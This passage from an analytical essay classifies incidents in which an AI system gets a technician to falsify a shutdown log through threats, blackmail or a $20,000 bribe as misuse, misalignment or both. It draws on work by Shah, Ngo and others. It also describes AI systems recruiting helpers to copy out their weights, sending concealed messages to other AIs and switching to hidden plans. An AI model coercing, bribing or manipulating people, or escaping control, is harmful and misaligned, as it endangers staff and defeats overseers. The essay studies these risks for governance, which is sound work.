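The technician in case C is more like a corrupt employee than a hacker. Security specialists call this an insider risk, and *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) quotes a definition that covers harm done "wittingly or unwittingly" by someone with authorised access. This definition is a sensible basis for deciding who may enter the server room, but it is little help in telling case A from case C because both technicians are insiders.

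Shah and colleagues give one example with a human accomplice, in which a misaligned AI system recruits a malicious actor to help copy its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) out of the company. They call this a combination of misuse and misalignment, although the AI system does the recruiting. The example fits the reason for their definition better than it fits the wording. It also leaves unclear whether a technician who wants $20,000 and wishes nobody any harm counts as "malicious".

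### Four possible answers

On one view, every case is misalignment, and the person who helps the AI is only a means. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (Dassanayake, Demetroudi et al., 2025) takes this view, describing bribery ("inducement") and threats or blackmail ("coercion") as two ways a misaligned AI system changes a person's incentives. Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* also classes the blackmail in its tests as misaligned behaviour, because the model had received a harmless request.

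Shah and colleagues' paper contains a good argument for this answer. They regard misalignment as a property of the AI system itself, which someone could in principle assess by examining the model alone. The technician's fear or greed is not in the model, so if the same model wrote the messages in cases A and C, those motives cannot make it misaligned in one case and not in the other.

The answer is correct about the AI system but leaves out the technician. If the company repairs the system after case C and does nothing else, it still employs someone who will falsify a log for $20,000, and a human competitor could make the next offer.

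Another answer is that the event becomes misuse once the helper acts freely. The idea comes from the law of causation, where a result can be attributed to a person whose act was free and informed. On this view, case A is misalignment and case C is misuse.

Suppose the AI system sends the offer of $20,000 to ten technicians, and three accept. A regulator following this rule would record three cases of misuse and seven of misalignment, even though the system did the same thing each time. The label would depend on what each technician decided after the system had sent the offer. A developer reading the record might strengthen the model's defences against misuse without making it any less likely to offer bribes.

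Acting freely is also too broad a test for misuse. Dassanayake and colleagues describe an AI system persuading employees that it deserves moral consideration and should be free of its restrictions. These employees act freely and believe they are doing right. Calling them misusers would group them with people who use AI to attack power stations.

Case C is better described as two faults, which should be counted separately. In *Misalignment and misuse*, Grace (2020) imagines a businessman, Bob, who buys an AI system to plan his company's strategy. He suspects that such systems will eventually control everything, but his business will do well in the meantime. When the AI systems take over the world's resources, Grace concludes that Bob and the AI "chose it together". The outcome required both Bob's misuse and the AI system's misalignment.

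Case C has the same structure on a much smaller scale, because either side could have prevented the false entry. The technician may know less than Bob and have no idea what the server does. But Bob doesn't want the disaster either. He accepts the risk of it to get something he wants, and so does a technician who takes the money without asking questions.

"Misuse" does not fit case C, because misuse as defined here requires a person who directs the AI system, and the technician does not direct it. It is clearer to record misalignment by the AI system and, separately, willing help by the technician. In case A, there is only misalignment to record. Case D includes a willing act (the $500 photographs) and, a month later, a coerced one.

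If the technician in case C had asked the AI system to write a false threat as an alibi, that request would be misuse in the full sense, because the technician would have been giving the instructions, at least for the threat.

The last answer is that these events are neither misuse nor misalignment. One version is that the helper is a victim. That is clearly true of the technician in case A, but it doesn't explain what went wrong with the AI system, since a misaligned system can have victims.

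The other version attributes the harm to social conditions. *Why I hate the “accident vs. misuse” AI x-risk dichotomy*, a forum post about AI disasters on a far larger scale, argues that the labels "accident" and "misuse" hide such causes. "Accident" suggests that nobody could have predicted the disaster, when people often knew of the risk and did not take it seriously enough, and "misuse" suggests a villain. In case C, neither word would draw attention to a company that left one employee alone at night with an AI system that could spend money.

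The company should change those conditions. But Shah and colleagues use "structural risk" only for harm that nobody could have prevented just by changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls. In case C, an AI system that behaved properly would not have made the offer, so the case is not structural in their sense.

Payment could lead to structural harm in other cases. For example, hundreds of AI agents might each pay a worker to buy one packet of the same medicine for a customer, and a town's pharmacies might run out. Every order would be honest, and changing any one agent or worker would not prevent the shortage.

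A simple mistake can also be neither misuse nor misalignment. Suppose the company's security team asks the AI system to write a fake threat for a staff exercise, and it reaches the technician, who knows nothing about the exercise, because the mailing list is out of date. Nobody intended harm, and the AI system had no way to know that this recipient would take the message seriously. Shah and colleagues give a similar example, in which an AI system jokes about death without knowing that the user is at a funeral.

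The technician might still have a defence of duress, so an excused helper is no proof of misalignment.

Better training would not remove all such cases. In a report for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) distinguish misalignment from "pure malfunctions", and think some such malfunctions might still happen even if researchers solved alignment.

### Ngo's argument for dropping the distinction

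Richard Ngo questions whether we need separate categories for misuse and misalignment. In *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, a short talk based on research he did at OpenAI, he argues that as AI systems become agents, people will misuse them by giving them a task and leaving them to carry it out. After that first step, the agent will look much like one that decided to do harm on its own.

The technician receives the same words in Case A and the directed variant, and for the first few hours the company should respond to both in the same way. It should get the police to the daughter, cut off the AI system's accounts and save the records.

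Ngo also thinks the technical work on misuse and misalignment overlaps. Much of the software that monitors what users ask for can also monitor what the AI system does. Detecting a model that may suddenly switch to a hidden plan is similar to detecting one in which somebody has planted a secret trigger. One AI system sending another a concealed message that makes it misbehave resembles a user getting round a model's safeguards with a cleverly worded prompt.

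He argues that who is involved matters more for governments. Terrorists and states could both misuse AI to make biological weapons, but policies that work against terrorists may fail against a state that has its own models. Similarly, a misaligned AI system on an isolated server is a very different problem from one that an army uses.

Ngo would replace the categories of misuse and misalignment with the "misaligned coalition", a group of humans and AI systems that tries to gain power illegitimately. He says we usually do not need to know whether the humans or the AI systems are in charge. This approach is attractive when nobody can find out, as in Scott Shambaugh's case.

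The idea fits the technician less well. In case C, the technician wants money, and one false log entry can hardly be called a grab for power. In case A, it is unclear whether the technician belongs to the coalition. We would not normally count a bank official as a member of the gang holding his family hostage. Deciding who belongs would require asking who joined willingly, the same question that made the paid helper hard to classify.

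The main reply to Ngo is that the two cases need different repairs even where the emergency response is the same. In the directed variant, the engineer is still a danger after the company replaces the AI system, because the engineer can look for another tool. In case A there is no such person to remove, so the company has to change or replace the system.

Measures against misalignment can make misuse worse. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) point out that people can carry out a harmful plan with an AI system only if it is aligned enough to follow their wishes. They argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. Their argument is about future systems that surpass humans at virtually every kind of thinking, but they say a milder form of the same tradeoff might exist for current systems.

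If the company trained the maintenance system to follow its users' instructions more faithfully, the system might make fewer threats of its own, of the kind in case A, but it would also obey the engineer more reliably. Training it never to threaten anyone would help in both cases. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung accept that, in principle, alignment need not increase the risk of misuse.

A company that does not yet know whether an incident was misuse or misalignment should begin with measures that work against both. Stix and colleagues recommend giving an AI system only the resources and permissions that its task requires. They also warn that future systems may manipulate poorly informed users into granting more. A program that plans maintenance probably does not need its own payment account. Without one, the program in case D could still have promised $20,000, but it could not have paid the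 $500 that gave it a hold over the technician.

Ngo's argument is therefore persuasive as applied to the first night, but much weaker for the following month, when the company has to choose between retraining a model and dismissing an engineer.

### Whether the legal excuse should decide

A criminal court's verdict on the helper does not necessarily settle whether an event is misuse or misalignment. Under a rule based on the verdict, the event would be misalignment, with the AI system at fault, if the law excused the helper, and misuse, with a human at fault, if the law convicted the helper. Grey and Segerie's test also asks who or what bears primary responsibility, but they sort risks this way to find out where to intervene, and a criminal court has a different purpose.

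Case B shows a flaw in the rule. The technician has no defence of duress, so the event would count as misuse. Yet the AI system found the secret, chose the victim and wrote the demand, and without the message the technician would have switched the server off. It would be strange to tell the developer that its model had worked properly and a bad user was to blame.

The rule would also make the category depend on facts that have nothing to do with the AI system:

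- **The country.** A blackmailed helper could at least argue for a defence under Australia's federal Criminal Code, so the same message might count as misalignment there and as misuse in England.
- **The crime demanded.** If the AI system in case A demanded a killing instead of a false entry, the English bar on duress would turn misalignment into misuse, simply because the system had asked for something worse.
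- **The chance to get help.** In England, the same threat would probably count as misuse if the technician had eight hours to call the police, and might count as misalignment if they had ten minutes.

A German legal principle makes the coercer's role in a crime depend on whether the helper is excused, but even that determines only who is guilty, not whether a model needs retraining.

Verdicts also come too late, because the company must decide within days whether to reconnect the AI system and a trial may be a year away. But if evidence at the trial later shows that an engineer ordered the threat, the company should reclassify the event as misuse, whether or not the jury acquits the technician.

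Asking about safeguards gives a better answer for case B, though a mixed one. The technician gains only relief from the threat by making the false entry and, like the technician in case A, would probably welcome a safe way out. But this technician also has a secret to keep and so, like the one in case C, has a reason to hide the messages. The company should offer a confidential way to report blackmail but not rely on it alone. Having a second person confirm each shutdown would catch the false entry even if the technician stayed silent.

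The law therefore groups case B with case C, but for choosing safeguards, case B is somewhat closer to case A. This difference is reasonable because a court is deciding whether to punish someone, while the company is trying to prevent the next incident.

### One hundred invented incidents

The choice of category can greatly change the statistics. In an invented example, a regulator collects 100 incidents in which an AI system got an employee to falsify a record. The system threatened violence in 40, used blackmail in 30 and offered payment in 30.

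Suppose also that no person directed the AI system in any of the incidents. All 40 employees who faced violence have a good defence of duress, and the other 60 have no defence.

| What decides the category | Misalignment | Misuse | Safeguards the count would favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a person directed the AI system | 100 | 0 | Retraining the model, limiting its accounts and monitoring its messages |
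| Whether the helper acted freely | 70 | 30 | The same measures, with some money for checks on bribery |
| Whether the law would convict the helper | 40 | 60 | Vetting staff, investigating them and prosecuting them |

The share counted as misuse ranges from zero to 60% depending on the rule, although the AI systems did the same things. A regulator who used the legal rule might spend most of the budget on employees, including 30 whom an AI system had blackmailed. A regulator who asked only whether a person had directed the system would leave AI developers with no excuse, but might overlook the 30 employees who took money.

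The legal count is also unstable. If ten of the 40 employees who faced violence turned out to have had plenty of time to get help, the number of cases counted as misuse under English law would probably rise from 60 to 70.

Suppose an investigation finds that a human manager secretly ordered ten of the 40 threats of violence. Under the rule based on who directed the AI system, the number of misuse incidents rises from 0 to 10. The other two rules still give 30 and 60, because the ten employees were neither free nor guilty. The best reason to reject both rules is that they would count those ten incidents as misalignment, even though those are the only incidents in which anybody misused an AI system.

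Counting the two faults separately avoids this error, but the percentages then depend on whether the regulator divides by incidents or by labels. In the original set, the regulator would record 100 cases of misalignment and 30 of willing help, or 130 labels for 100 incidents. Willing help is present in 30% of the incidents but makes up 23% of the labels.

Published figures can differ for the same reason. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, keeps a large collection of reported AI incidents. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) charts the harms in those records as shares of all labels and leaves out any label at or below 0.5%. A chart like that could omit an uncommon kind of incident, such as blackmail by an AI system acting alone, even if every case were serious.

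People also fail to report incidents. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, most evidence on harm from AI-generated fake content comes from incident databases, and victims of AI-enabled fraud often stay silent because they are embarrassed or afraid of further harm. Blackmailed employees have the same reasons to stay silent, and employees who took a bribe have a stronger reason, because reporting it would mean admitting their own misconduct.

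Suppose everyone threatened with violence reports it, along with half of those blackmailed and a tenth of those paid. The regulator would then see 40 threats, 15 cases of blackmail and 3 payments, or 58 incidents in all. Under the rule based on free action, the share of misuse would appear to fall from 30% to about 5%, mainly because most bribed employees had kept quiet.

The regulator would do better to record the facts before choosing a label. One column could show who directed the AI system, with "nobody" and "unknown" as possible entries. A second could show why the helper acted, and a third could show whether a court convicted them. The first two entries would be "nobody" and "payment" for Case C, and "engineer" and "threat of violence" for the directed variant. Shambaugh's case has no helper, and its first entry would be "unknown" until someone produced the full record of the operator's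 instructions.
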